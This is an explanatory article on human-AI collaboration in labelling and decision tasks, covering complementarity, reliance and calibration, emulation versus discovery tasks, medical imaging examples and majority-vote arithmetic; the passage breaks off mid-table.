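# Human-AI collaboration when the AI is better than the person at hard labelling and decision tasks

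## Labels, ground truth and the three scores to compare

In human-AI collaboration on labelling and decision tasks, a person and an AI system judge the same case and produce one answer. The case may be a post that a moderator has to keep or remove, a chest X-ray, a loan application, or a sentence to fact-check. Usually the AI gives advice and the person decides. This clearly makes sense when the person is the better judge, but on many such tasks the AI is now right more often, and then it is less clear what the person adds. Hospitals face this question, as do AI developers, who use human ratings to train and check their models.

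### From a rating to an accuracy score

A label is an answer from a fixed list attached to one case. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked 1,918 sentences. The paper gives this one as typical: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." It comes from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot to a question about why some lakes are green, and the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. A rater recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, would see the question, the answer and the sentence to check, search the web for a couple of minutes, and pick a label such as "Accurate" from a short list.

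The ground truth is the answer against which a decision is scored. In this study, it was the answer given by at least two of three other people trained in fact-checking. Because this ground truth is a human verdict, the task is an emulation task, meaning that the AI is built to imitate human judgement. In a discovery task, the ground truth comes from outside human judgement, for instance from whether a borrower repaid a loan.

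The majority label is the answer that most of several independent labellers give to the same case. Single labellers make mistakes, and *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) describes pooling several labellers' answers as the common way to get a more confident estimate of the true label. Majority labels were also convenient, because a classifier in training normally needs one correct answer per example. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotation platforms were built around a single label per item, so most projects inherited the majority vote from their software. The same paper argues that where people's judgements vary with their social position, the majority label mostly reflects the largest group of raters. This is a serious problem when the task is labelling political posts, but much less of one when the task concerns fertilizer.

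Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth. On average, a single Prolific rater matched it on 75.1% of the sentences. The majority label, from about five and a half raters per sentence, matched it on 80.6%. The researchers' AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini with a search tool, matched it on 87.7%.

### How often the AI is ahead

A lead of that size over a paid rater is no longer unusual. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with Prolific participants on nine sets of questions. The model was more accurate than the average participant on all nine. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it scored 98.3% and the average participant scored 79.8%. The participants' majority label beat the model on only one set, a deception-detection test called Hidden Agenda, by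 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one item out of 60.

The AI does better partly because a researcher can ask it the same question many times and keep the most common answer, as Xu and colleagues did with 20 responses per item, whereas a rater answers once, often in a hurry and without special knowledge of the subject. Crowd workers are also fairly easy to outperform. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, on its text-labelling tasks, agreement between language models and human annotators rose and fell with the agreement among those annotators, while crowd workers agreed with them consistently less. But AI can outperform professionals too. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

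The AI's lead varies a great deal by task, though. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI, found that the lead was concentrated in decision tasks, where the answer is a choice among fixed options. On creation tasks, such as writing, people and AI scored about the same. Some tasks that people find easy were still hard for AI in 2026. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field published that April, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

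### Augmentation and complementarity

There are three accuracies to compare: the person's alone, the AI's alone, and that of the aided person, who sees the AI's advice before making the final decision. Suppose a rater scores 75% alone and 81% with advice from an AI that scores 85%. This is augmentation, because the aided person does better than the same person without the AI. Complementarity is the stronger claim that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This pair does not achieve it, because the AI alone scores four points higher than the aided rater.

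Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors. If L is the error made over a set of cases, a pair achieves complementarity when

L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

For the rater above, the pair's error is 19% and the smaller of the other two is 15%, so the condition fails.

People can gain more from AI help on a task where they still score below the AI than on one where they beat it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with help. The help added 14 points for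 the reviews and 9 for the birds, but only the bird pairs scored higher than both the person alone and the AI alone. The review pairs scored four points lower than the AI alone.

The averages show the same split. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35) across only 171 comparisons. The second set is smaller because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those that did may differ from the rest. Still, their 2024 review of mostly older, non-generative systems found the same pattern (g = 0.64 and −0.23) in an almost entirely different set of studies.

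Augmentation is still worth measuring. Where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, the comparison with the unaided person can be the useful one. The AI's own score is still worth having in such cases, since it shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping a person involved.

Complementarity has limits as a goal. Ferrario and colleagues note that it is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It can also be confirmed only once the ground truth is known, which doesn't help a person deciding a current case. Under the strict definition, a gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, regardless of the time and effort it took, and a gain over the whole set can hide a loss for some group within it.

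### A table of 1,000 cases

The separate scores of the person and the AI don't show whether the two make mistakes on the same cases, which matters a good deal when they work together. The invented figures below give the overlap in errors for the rater at 75% and the AI at 85%, each working alone on the same 1,000 cases.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 680 | 170 | 850 |
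| **AI wrong** | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| **Total** | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. It would fail only on the 80 cases that both get wrong, and so score 92%, the most that anyone could reach by choosing between these two sets of answers. No such chooser can exist, because it would need to know the ground truth already.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names and formulas to the cells that matter. Write H = 1 when the person is right and H = 0 when the person is wrong, and A = 1 or A = 0 likewise for the AI. Then:

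- Opportunity = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) = 70 / 1,000 = 7%
- Risk = Pr(H = 0, A = 1) = 170 / 1,000 = 17%
- Perfect chooser = Pr(A = 1) + opportunity = 85% + 7% = 92%

Opportunity is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person, working alone, gets right. Risk is the share in which the person's answer would replace a right AI answer with a wrong one. Risk minus opportunity is the AI's lead, ten points, because the cases that both get right count equally towards the AI's and the person's scores. Risk is therefore larger than opportunity whenever the AI is ahead. If the task is yes-or-no, the person and the AI disagree on exactly 240 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 170 of them, or 71%.

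The size of the opportunity depends on how much the AI's and the person's errors overlap, as well as on the AI's lead. If the AI is right on 85% of cases and the person on 75%, the opportunity can be anywhere from zero, where the person is right only on cases the AI also gets right, to 15%, where the person is right on every case the AI gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%. The figure in the table is lower because hard cases tend to be hard for both. The person is right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right, but on only 47% of those it gets wrong.

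An opportunity of 7% is plausible, if a little cautious, for an AI with a ten-point lead. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scored 65.3%, and a perfect chooser would have scored 78.0%. However, the human answers came from committees of three, and the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which a model did poorly in screening, which leaves people more to correct. Xu and colleagues, whose AI scored 19 points above the majority label, found an opportunity of 8.9%.

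The perfect chooser's 92% is the highest score possible from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, but collaboration can in principle score higher. An aided person might get some of the remaining 80 cases right, for example by reading a source that the AI found but misread. Ferrario and colleagues' definition allows for this, since the pair's final answer may differ from both initial answers. In a yes-or-no task, these cases are hard to find because the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so nothing draws attention to the error.

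### Reliance and calibration

An aided person can make two kinds of mistake with the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. The same person can do both. In the earlier example, the rater could reach 81% by keeping the 680 answers that both had right, adopting the AI's answer in 110 of the 170 cases where only the AI was right, and keeping their own answer in 20 of the 70 cases where only the rater was right. That makes 810 right answers, with 60 cases lost to under-reliance and 50 to over-reliance.

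The count of 50 uses the stricter, step-by-step definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which counts over-reliance only when the person first had the right answer, then saw wrong advice and switched. A looser count would add the 80 cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. But when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI.

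An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that are both right 90% of the time, but only one is less confident when it is wrong. That model is far more useful to a person deciding when to step in. Calibration alone does not guarantee this drop in confidence, so confidence must also differ between right and wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the person find the errors.

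Current models' stated confidence also often fails to match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 ranged from nearly calibrated to mildly overconfident. In that part of the audit, models from six laboratories gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with a stated confidence above 80%.

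## Tasks where AI imitates people and tasks where it finds what people miss

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) drew the distinction between emulation and discovery tasks in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 100 papers on experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice. They thought researchers often overlooked the distinction when choosing a task. It affects what an accuracy score measures. A fact-checking AI with an accuracy of 85% matches people's verdicts 85% of the time, while a loan-assessment AI with the same accuracy correctly predicts what borrowers do 85% of the time, whatever people expected.

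### Where the ground truth comes from

The distinction applies to tasks that have a right answer, at least in hindsight. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a person or whether a document is about sports, so developers collect people's answers and train a model to reproduce them. These are emulation tasks. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a discovery task, because the ground truth comes from what the defendant does after release rather than from the judge's decision. Spotting fake hotel reviews is also a discovery task, because the label depends on how the review was produced. In one dataset of Chicago hotel reviews, crowdworkers wrote the fake ones.

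The same subject matter can involve either kind of task, depending on what the model is trained to predict. If developers trained a model on judges' bail decisions instead of rearrests, it would learn to imitate the judges, including their mistakes, even with the same defendants and case files.

Lai and colleagues treat the expertise a task requires as separate from whether the task is emulation or discovery. Deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal requires medical training, but it is emulation because the doctor applies an existing standard. Finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan is discovery even for a specialist, because the truth depends on biological processes that the doctor cannot observe directly. Guessing a stranger's income from their age and education is also discovery, though it requires no training.

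### What is left for the person to do

Lai and colleagues write that researchers treat human performance as the upper bound in emulation tasks. If people define the right answer, an AI can at best match them, and its advice mostly helps by catching slips, as when a crowdworker who was not paying attention looks again and sees the mistake. This can happen in the task described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), where workers categorised 50 images, saw an AI recommendation after each choice, and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. On some images most people were right, and those who were wrong could often find the right answer by looking again with the AI's suggestion in mind.

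The same set also had images that the AI classified correctly but people found extremely hard, because the researchers who made the images had added visual noise. For those images, the best strategy was to accept the AI's answer blindly. The idea of an upper bound is already harder to apply here, because the label belongs to the picture without the noise, which the worker never sees. Adding noise therefore makes an ordinary recognition task somewhat more like discovery.

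In discovery tasks, people may do little better than chance. The people spotting fake hotel reviews in the previous section scored 55% alone, where guessing gives about 50%. This can be true of specialists too. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict which patients' knee osteoarthritis would get worse within 12 months. Their AUC was the probability that a randomly chosen patient who got worse received a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The junior radiologist reached 57.8% and the senior one 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Both said most of their decisions were virtually random.

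Crowd workers asked to mark reviews as real or fake would mostly guess, so Lai and colleagues consider human annotation the wrong way to get ground truth for such a task. Researchers have to get the labels by waiting for the outcome, running a better test, or creating the cases themselves.

A surprising answer from the AI is also much harder to check when the task is to find what people miss. If an AI labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, anyone can see the error. If it rates a healthy-looking patient as high-risk, it may have found a real pattern that people don't know about, or it may have picked up a coincidence in its training data. Lai and colleagues point out that people have trouble telling these apart.

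They also doubt that results from emulation tasks carry over to discovery tasks. Most of the experiments they surveyed used discovery tasks, where people have more to gain from help, and they suspect that some researchers used emulation tasks only because the datasets were available. AI benchmarks still mix the two. For example, one part of *System1-Arena* (2026) has 78,362 questions, some with labels from resolved events and software tests and others with labels from experts and annotators. An average over all of them shows how often the AI matches the labels, but not how much of that is agreement with people.

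### Why an explanation may not reveal an error

One obvious way to help a person judge a surprising answer is to have the AI explain it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, worked out when this can succeed. They started with three things that a person might understand about an AI's answer to a case X:

- the task boundary, f(X), which is the true answer
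- the model boundary, g(X), which is the AI's answer
- the model error, z(X), which is 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 otherwise.

A review of 32 papers found that every behavioural measure of understanding tested whether people understood the task boundary, the model boundary or the AI's errors. Researchers measure understanding of the task boundary by scoring the decisions people make after seeing AI advice. They measure understanding of the model boundary by asking people to guess what the AI will answer, and understanding of the AI's errors by checking whether people trust it only when it is right.

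Chen and colleagues write fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ for a person's beliefs about f, g and z. These beliefs depend on the person's intuitions about the task, which may be wrong. For example, someone predicting reoffending may have the intuition that older people tend not to reoffend.

In emulation tasks, the person is assumed to know the truth, so fᴴ(X) = f(X) in every case. Once the AI shows its answer, g(X), the person can find every error by comparing it with f(X). An explanation doesn't help the person find more errors, but it can help a developer who knows the right answers find out why the model gets some of them wrong.

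In a discovery task, the person sees the AI's answer, g(X), but does not know the correct answer, f(X). The usual explanations highlight the words or features that most influenced the AI's answer. Software computes these explanations from the model without using the correct answer, so for a given model and case they add no information about whether the AI is right. Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI's answer is the best the model can give, which rules out explanations containing a clue that the model failed to use.

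Such an explanation can therefore help a person predict what the AI will answer. But once the person has seen the answer, the explanation can help them find the truth or spot an error only if they have some intuition about the task. Someone with no such intuition does best by accepting every answer, so the person and the AI together cannot do better than the AI alone.

Their example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort documents by topic. The AI highlights the word "basketball" and answers "sports". The alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with that answer, and so get better at predicting the AI's answers. But it still doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell when the AI is wrong.

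A person who does have intuitions about a task can use an explanation to check whether the AI relied on something relevant and used it sensibly. For example, a reader may well distrust a prediction of reoffending if the explanation shows that it rests on the defendant's race. But this check only helps if the intuition is right. In the hotel dataset, the word "Chicago" counts as evidence that a review is fake. Chen and colleagues first present this as something human intuition would recognise as irrelevant, but later explain that it works because the crowdworkers were writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Rejecting the AI's answer because "Chicago" looked irrelevant would therefore mean ignoring useful evidence, at least in this dataset, while learning why the word matters could make a reader better at the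 task.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Real raters on an emulation task do not know the truth in every case. The Prolific raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study got about a quarter of the sentences wrong, so an explanation could have helped them notice what they had missed. Chen and colleagues themselves describe emulation and discovery as two ends of a spectrum. The result also covers only explanations computed from the model, whereas an AI fact-checker that quotes a web page brings in outside evidence that the rater can read. The rater still needs to understand the page and judge whether it is reliable, which takes the kind of knowledge Chen and colleagues call intuition. They suggest another way around the problem, which is to give people information about the AI's errors by telling them how often it is right in similar cases, for example that it is 90% accurate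 when "Chicago" is an important word.

### An experiment with hidden labels

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to see how people's intuitions affect their reliance on AI. Participants guessed whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The experiment used a Wizard-of-Oz design, meaning that the researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves. Each of the 242 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw eight profiles that gave only a person's age and education. The younger people in the profiles (aged 23 to 26) had master's degrees, and the older ones (46 to 49) had only been to middle school. Each profile appeared next to the AI's prediction, and either age or education was highlighted as the reason for it.

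The researchers replaced the words "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 participants, to make them something like the alien. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names. Half of the AI's predictions went against the common-sense view that education matters more than age, and people who couldn't see what the features were had little reason to object to those predictions.

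The researchers then looked at the 70 participants in the second group who held the expected intuitions that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

| AI's prediction | Fact highlighted as the reason | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.6% |
| Goes against the person's education | Age | 25.0% |
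| Goes against the person's education | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of explanations, because only the stated reason differs between them, not the predictions. A reason that made no sense to the participants, such as predicting a high income because someone is young, lowered agreement by only seven points, to 84%. Chen and colleagues note that the much lower figures in the other two rows don't show an effect of explanations, because these participants would probably have disagreed with those predictions anyway.

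The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, because the profiles were artificial and had no actual incomes to score against. Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly validate their theorems. It does show that people rely on the AI more when they know less about the task. This is sensible if the AI is good, but in this experiment the AI was as likely to contradict common sense as to follow it.

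### Two labels for the same knee X-ray

The same images, such as knee X-rays, can support both kinds of task. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no signs of the disease) to 4 (severe loss of joint space and deformed bone). If this grade is the ground truth, the task is emulation. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) calls the grading inherently subjective, and Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Knee-xRAI* that a one-grade disagreement can change whether a patient has surgery.

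Models trained on these grades tend to have trouble with the same cases as radiologists. The final model in *KneeFS-Net* (2026) misgraded 326 of 1,000 knees, all but three by a single grade. More than half of the misgraded knees (177) were grade 1, at the mild end of the scale, where radiologists often disagree with one another.

The ground truth can also be the patient's own pain. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions, as a remarkable finding, a neural network that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays. Its developers published it in 2021, so the technology is old, but the comparison is still unusually clear. They had X-rays from 4,172 patients in the United States, with a radiologist's grade and a pain score for each knee. The pain score came from a questionnaire about everyday movements such as straightening the leg. They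 trained the network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

On the test patients, the network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Both figures are low because many people with badly damaged knees feel little pain and many with healthy-looking knees feel a lot. The network's advantage was larger in explaining why Black patients reported more pain than others. Their pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. With the network's score in place of the grade, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network explained 43% of it.

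The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful disease that the standard grade leaves out, and those signs mattered more for Black patients. The developers suggest one possible reason: doctors created the grading scale decades ago by studying white British patients. An AI that perfectly imitated the radiologists would have left out the same signs.

This is a discovery task because the ground truth doesn't come from people making the same judgement as the AI. Patients report the pain scores, but they are describing how the knee feels and aren't asked to interpret the X-ray. The developers did use the radiologists' work in training, though. They had the network predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, alongside pain, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

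### Real patterns and spurious ones

A network that finds what radiologists miss in knee X-rays might also be using patterns that have nothing to do with the knee. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers used X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The models had some success, with an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Medical Independent (2025). Knees don't plausibly reveal these habits, but models can exploit differences in X-ray equipment, for example, which may happen to correlate with differences in what patients eat and drink.

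The pain network could have gone wrong in a similar way. As *Algorithmic encoding* notes, neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, which nobody had known was possible. Since Black patients reported more pain, a network could predict pain fairly well just by recognising race. The developers therefore checked whether it still predicted pain within racial groups, and it did so better than the radiologists' grade. They also found no evidence that it relied on flaws in the images or on the hospital where the patient joined the study. They could not say which features of the knee it used.

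These checks needed data on hundreds of patients. A doctor with one X-ray and a heatmap of the regions that influenced the network's score can't repeat them, and has to decide from experience whether those parts of the knee should matter. This is the situation Chen and colleagues describe. The refried beans error is easy to spot because the prediction is absurd, but a spurious pattern that happened to predict pain would look reasonable.

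A newer example is EchoNext, an AI published in 2025 that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its ground truth comes from a different test, an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. Its developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and scans from over 230,000 patients, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. On a sample of 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext scored 77% and cardiologists 64%, TechTarget reports. According to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*, the cardiologists scored 69% when they could see EchoNext's risk score, which was still eight points below the AI.

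A more recent system from Imperial College London identified up to 81% of heart failure cases from ECGs in a trial of 67,000 US patients. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* reports that the system finds signs in an ECG that clinicians cannot detect. If so, a cardiologist who doubts one of its answers gains little by studying the ECG for longer and would do better to order an ultrasound scan.

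### Toxic comments and expert panels

Some tasks don't clearly belong to either group. Whether a comment is toxic depends on how people react to it, and Lai and colleagues point out that one person's verdict is hard for anyone else to refute. An experiment needs a fixed answer to score participants against, and one experiment they surveyed used the consensus of other people. Participants therefore had to predict whether others considered the comment toxic.

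Predicting the consensus rating of a comment is emulation, because the ground truth comes from people. But it doesn't meet the condition that Chen and colleagues attach to emulation, because no single rater knows the consensus. Raters know their own reactions but have to guess everyone else's, much as a lender has to guess whether a borrower will repay. An AI trained on many raters' verdicts may be better at guessing the consensus than any of the people who contributed to it. A rater who disagrees with the AI might still be right about the comment, even if the experiment scores their answer as wrong because it differs from the consensus.

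The published label may not even match what most people think. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morals and humour, and had 117 people each answer some of them. On average, their answers matched the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. The match was 88% for simple ethical questions, but only 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. An AI with a perfect score on that benchmark would be imitating its labels rather than people in general. For questions like these, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the AI with the whole spread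 of human answers instead of a single label.

Diagnoses by an expert panel mix imitation and discovery in another way. The disease is a fact about the patient's body, so the task seems to be discovery, but the label records what the experts concluded. The type of task depends on what information the experts had. If three radiologists graded the same X-ray that the AI sees, the AI is learning to imitate radiologists. If they also had a tissue sample, or knew how the patient fared a year later, the label contains information that isn't available to someone looking only at the X-ray, and the task is closer to discovery. The MRI example from Lai and colleagues could be either, depending on whether the label comes from tissue or from a radiologist's report.

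EchoNext falls somewhere between these two kinds of task. AJMC (2025) notes that its disease labels came from echocardiogram reports, which depend on clinicians' interpretation and so could introduce bias. An AI trained on such labels can outperform cardiologists at reading ECGs and still repeat the mistakes clinicians make when reading echocardiograms.

### Whether people are still the upper bound

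Even if an AI can beat each individual rater on some emulation tasks, people are still the upper bound on others, in the sense that they agree with one another more than the model agrees with them. *KneeFS-Net* compared its model with three radiologists using a form of kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and larger disagreements between grades count more heavily. In one group of patients, the radiologists' average agreement with one another was 0.849, and the model's average agreement with them was 0.784. The gap was wider in a second group, where the figures were 0.869 and 0.764.

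The model scored higher against the three radiologists' consensus: 0.803 in the first group and 0.823 in the second. *KneeFS-Net* warns against comparing these figures with the agreement between individual radiologists, because a consensus of three is less noisy than any one radiologist's reading.

On other tasks, the AI is clearly better than people. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI beat both the average rater and the raters' majority label, even though the task was to imitate people.

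A small calculation shows how this can happen without the AI knowing anything that people don't. Take a yes-or-no task in which each rater has an independent 80% chance of giving the answer that most people would give. A panel of three, deciding by majority, arrives at that answer 89.6% of the time. If the panel's verdict is the ground truth, then:

- another single rater matches it 73.8% of the time
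- a second panel of three matches it 81.4% of the time
- an AI that always gives the answer most people would give matches it 89.6% of the time.

The AI beats every individual rater, and it also beats a second panel with exactly the same abilities as the first. It has only learned what people would say on average, without any one person's slips. Human judgement in general is still the limit, but only the panel that set the ground truth reaches it, because that panel scores 100% by definition. So there is little reason to assume that a rater working with the AI can spot its errors just because the task is to imitate people.

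But good average agreement doesn't prove that the AI has learned what people would say. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), people and eight AI judges (two language models, each playing four personas) decided whether clusters of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. The majority of the AI judges agreed with the human majority about as well as the people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.50 to 0.58). Yet the AI judges tended to see disinformation where people did not, and they did badly on relevant narratives that were missing from the existing list. In one run, people had flagged 76 of these new narratives, and all eight AI judges agreed on only 12.

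An emulation task also can't show that an AI is better than the panel it imitates, because every disagreement counts as the AI's error, even when the AI has detected something real that the panel overlooked. If the developers of the pain network had scored it only against radiologists' grades, the extra signs of disease it found in Black patients' knees would have counted as errors. The developers could tell that these signs were real only because they had also asked the patients how much their knees hurt.

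## When following the majority label improves one person's decision

Whether switching to the majority label improves a person's decision depends on where the ground truth comes from.

In some tasks the majority label is the ground truth. If the question is whether most raters would call a comment toxic, anyone who adopts the label most raters gave is right by definition. This holds only if the raters who gave the label are the same ones the question is about. In the calculation at the end of the previous section, a panel of three matched the verdict of an equally good panel only 81.4% of the time.

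In other tasks the ground truth comes from somewhere else, such as a tissue sample or a later event. Following the majority then helps in the cases where the majority is right and the person is wrong, and does harm in the cases where the majority is wrong and the person is right. Write M = 1 when the majority label is right and H = 1 when the person is right. For someone who always follows the majority,

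gain = Pr(M = 1, H = 0) − Pr(M = 0, H = 1).

As with risk and opportunity earlier, this difference equals the majority label's overall accuracy minus the person's. The question is therefore when a majority is more accurate than one of its members.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). In total:

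Pr(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person is right 75% of the time, this gives 0.422 + 0.422, or 84.4%. If each is right only 40% of the time, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is worse than one person alone.

Subtracting p from the formula gives the gain from voting, p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The gain is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. It is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when each person is right about 79% of the time. Adding voters increases both the gains and the losses. With five voters, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if each person is right 75% of the time, but only 31.7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

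Suppose a fourth person, also right 75% of the time, compares their answers with the majority label of the other three. Over 1,000 cases, following the majority would correct 211 of this person's errors and replace 117 of their right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 94 right answers. The majority is right in 64% of the disagreements, so a person who always follows it will be right more often overall, even though they give up a right answer in the other 36%.

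Someone who is right 90% of the time would be less accurate if they followed the same majority. Even a majority vote that includes this expert can be less accurate than the expert alone. With two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, notes that in earlier experiments on visual perception, when people differed a lot in skill, their combined decisions were worse than those of the best individual. Research on breast and skin cancer diagnosis had similar results. To use this finding, a hospital would need a set of cases with known answers to identify its best reader.

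The threshold of one half applies only to questions with two possible answers. If 40 out of 100 people choose the right answer and the other 60 split evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer still wins the vote easily.

### When labellers make the same mistakes

Real labellers' errors are rarely independent, which reduces the gain from voting. In the simplest model, the three people who are each right 75% of the time all give the same answer in some share c of the cases, perhaps because they learned the same rule, and answer independently in the rest. The gain is then 9.4 × (1 − c) percentage points. The majority scores 84.4% if they always answer independently, 79.7% if they do so in half the cases, and 75%, the same as one person, if they never do.

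A more realistic model includes some cases that mislead most people. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the cases and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, for an average of 75%. A majority vote of three raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easy cases but lowers it to 21.6% on the misleading ones, for an overall score of 78.3%. Five voters score 78.4%, and seven score 77.9%. Adding still more labellers lowers the score towards 75%, because a very large group's majority gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every misleading case wrong.

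*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) measured how much overlap between judgements matters when answers are pooled by confidence instead of by majority vote. Participants judged which of two wavy lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired up the answers. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer in a pair was right more often than the less confident one, by 6.62 percentage points when the two came from different people and by 2.68 points when both came from the same person a week apart. Different people's decisions had a correlation of 0.02, while one person's two decisions had a correlation of 0.63.

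### How much the majority gains in practice

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, pooling raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five raters with 75.1% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 90%. The gain was a little over a third of what it would have been with independent errors, probably because a sentence that misled one rater tended to mislead the others.

Practice helped more than combining labels did. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had checked more sentences, individuals averaged 82.7% on their own, higher than the majority label had scored earlier.

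Jain and colleagues also had raters check the sentences on which the AI was least confident, this time with web evidence that the AI had selected. On 280 of these sentences, individuals scored 75.1% (coincidentally the same figure as before) and the majority label scored 84.5%. The gain of more than nine points was larger than before, although reading the same evidence might be expected to lead people to make the same mistakes and so make pooling less useful. Perhaps the evidence resolved confusions the raters shared and left mostly individual mistakes, which a vote can remove.

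Xu and colleagues compared individuals with the majority label from up to three people on a wider range of tasks. Without SimpleQA Verified, where the AI made almost no mistakes, individuals averaged 43.5% and the majority label averaged 49.9%.

| Question set | One person | Majority label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 58.5% | 69.4% | +10.9 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 51.5% | 61.1% | +9.6 |
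| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | +6.0 |
| BIG-Bench (mixed hard tasks) | 24.0% | 29.7% | +5.7 |
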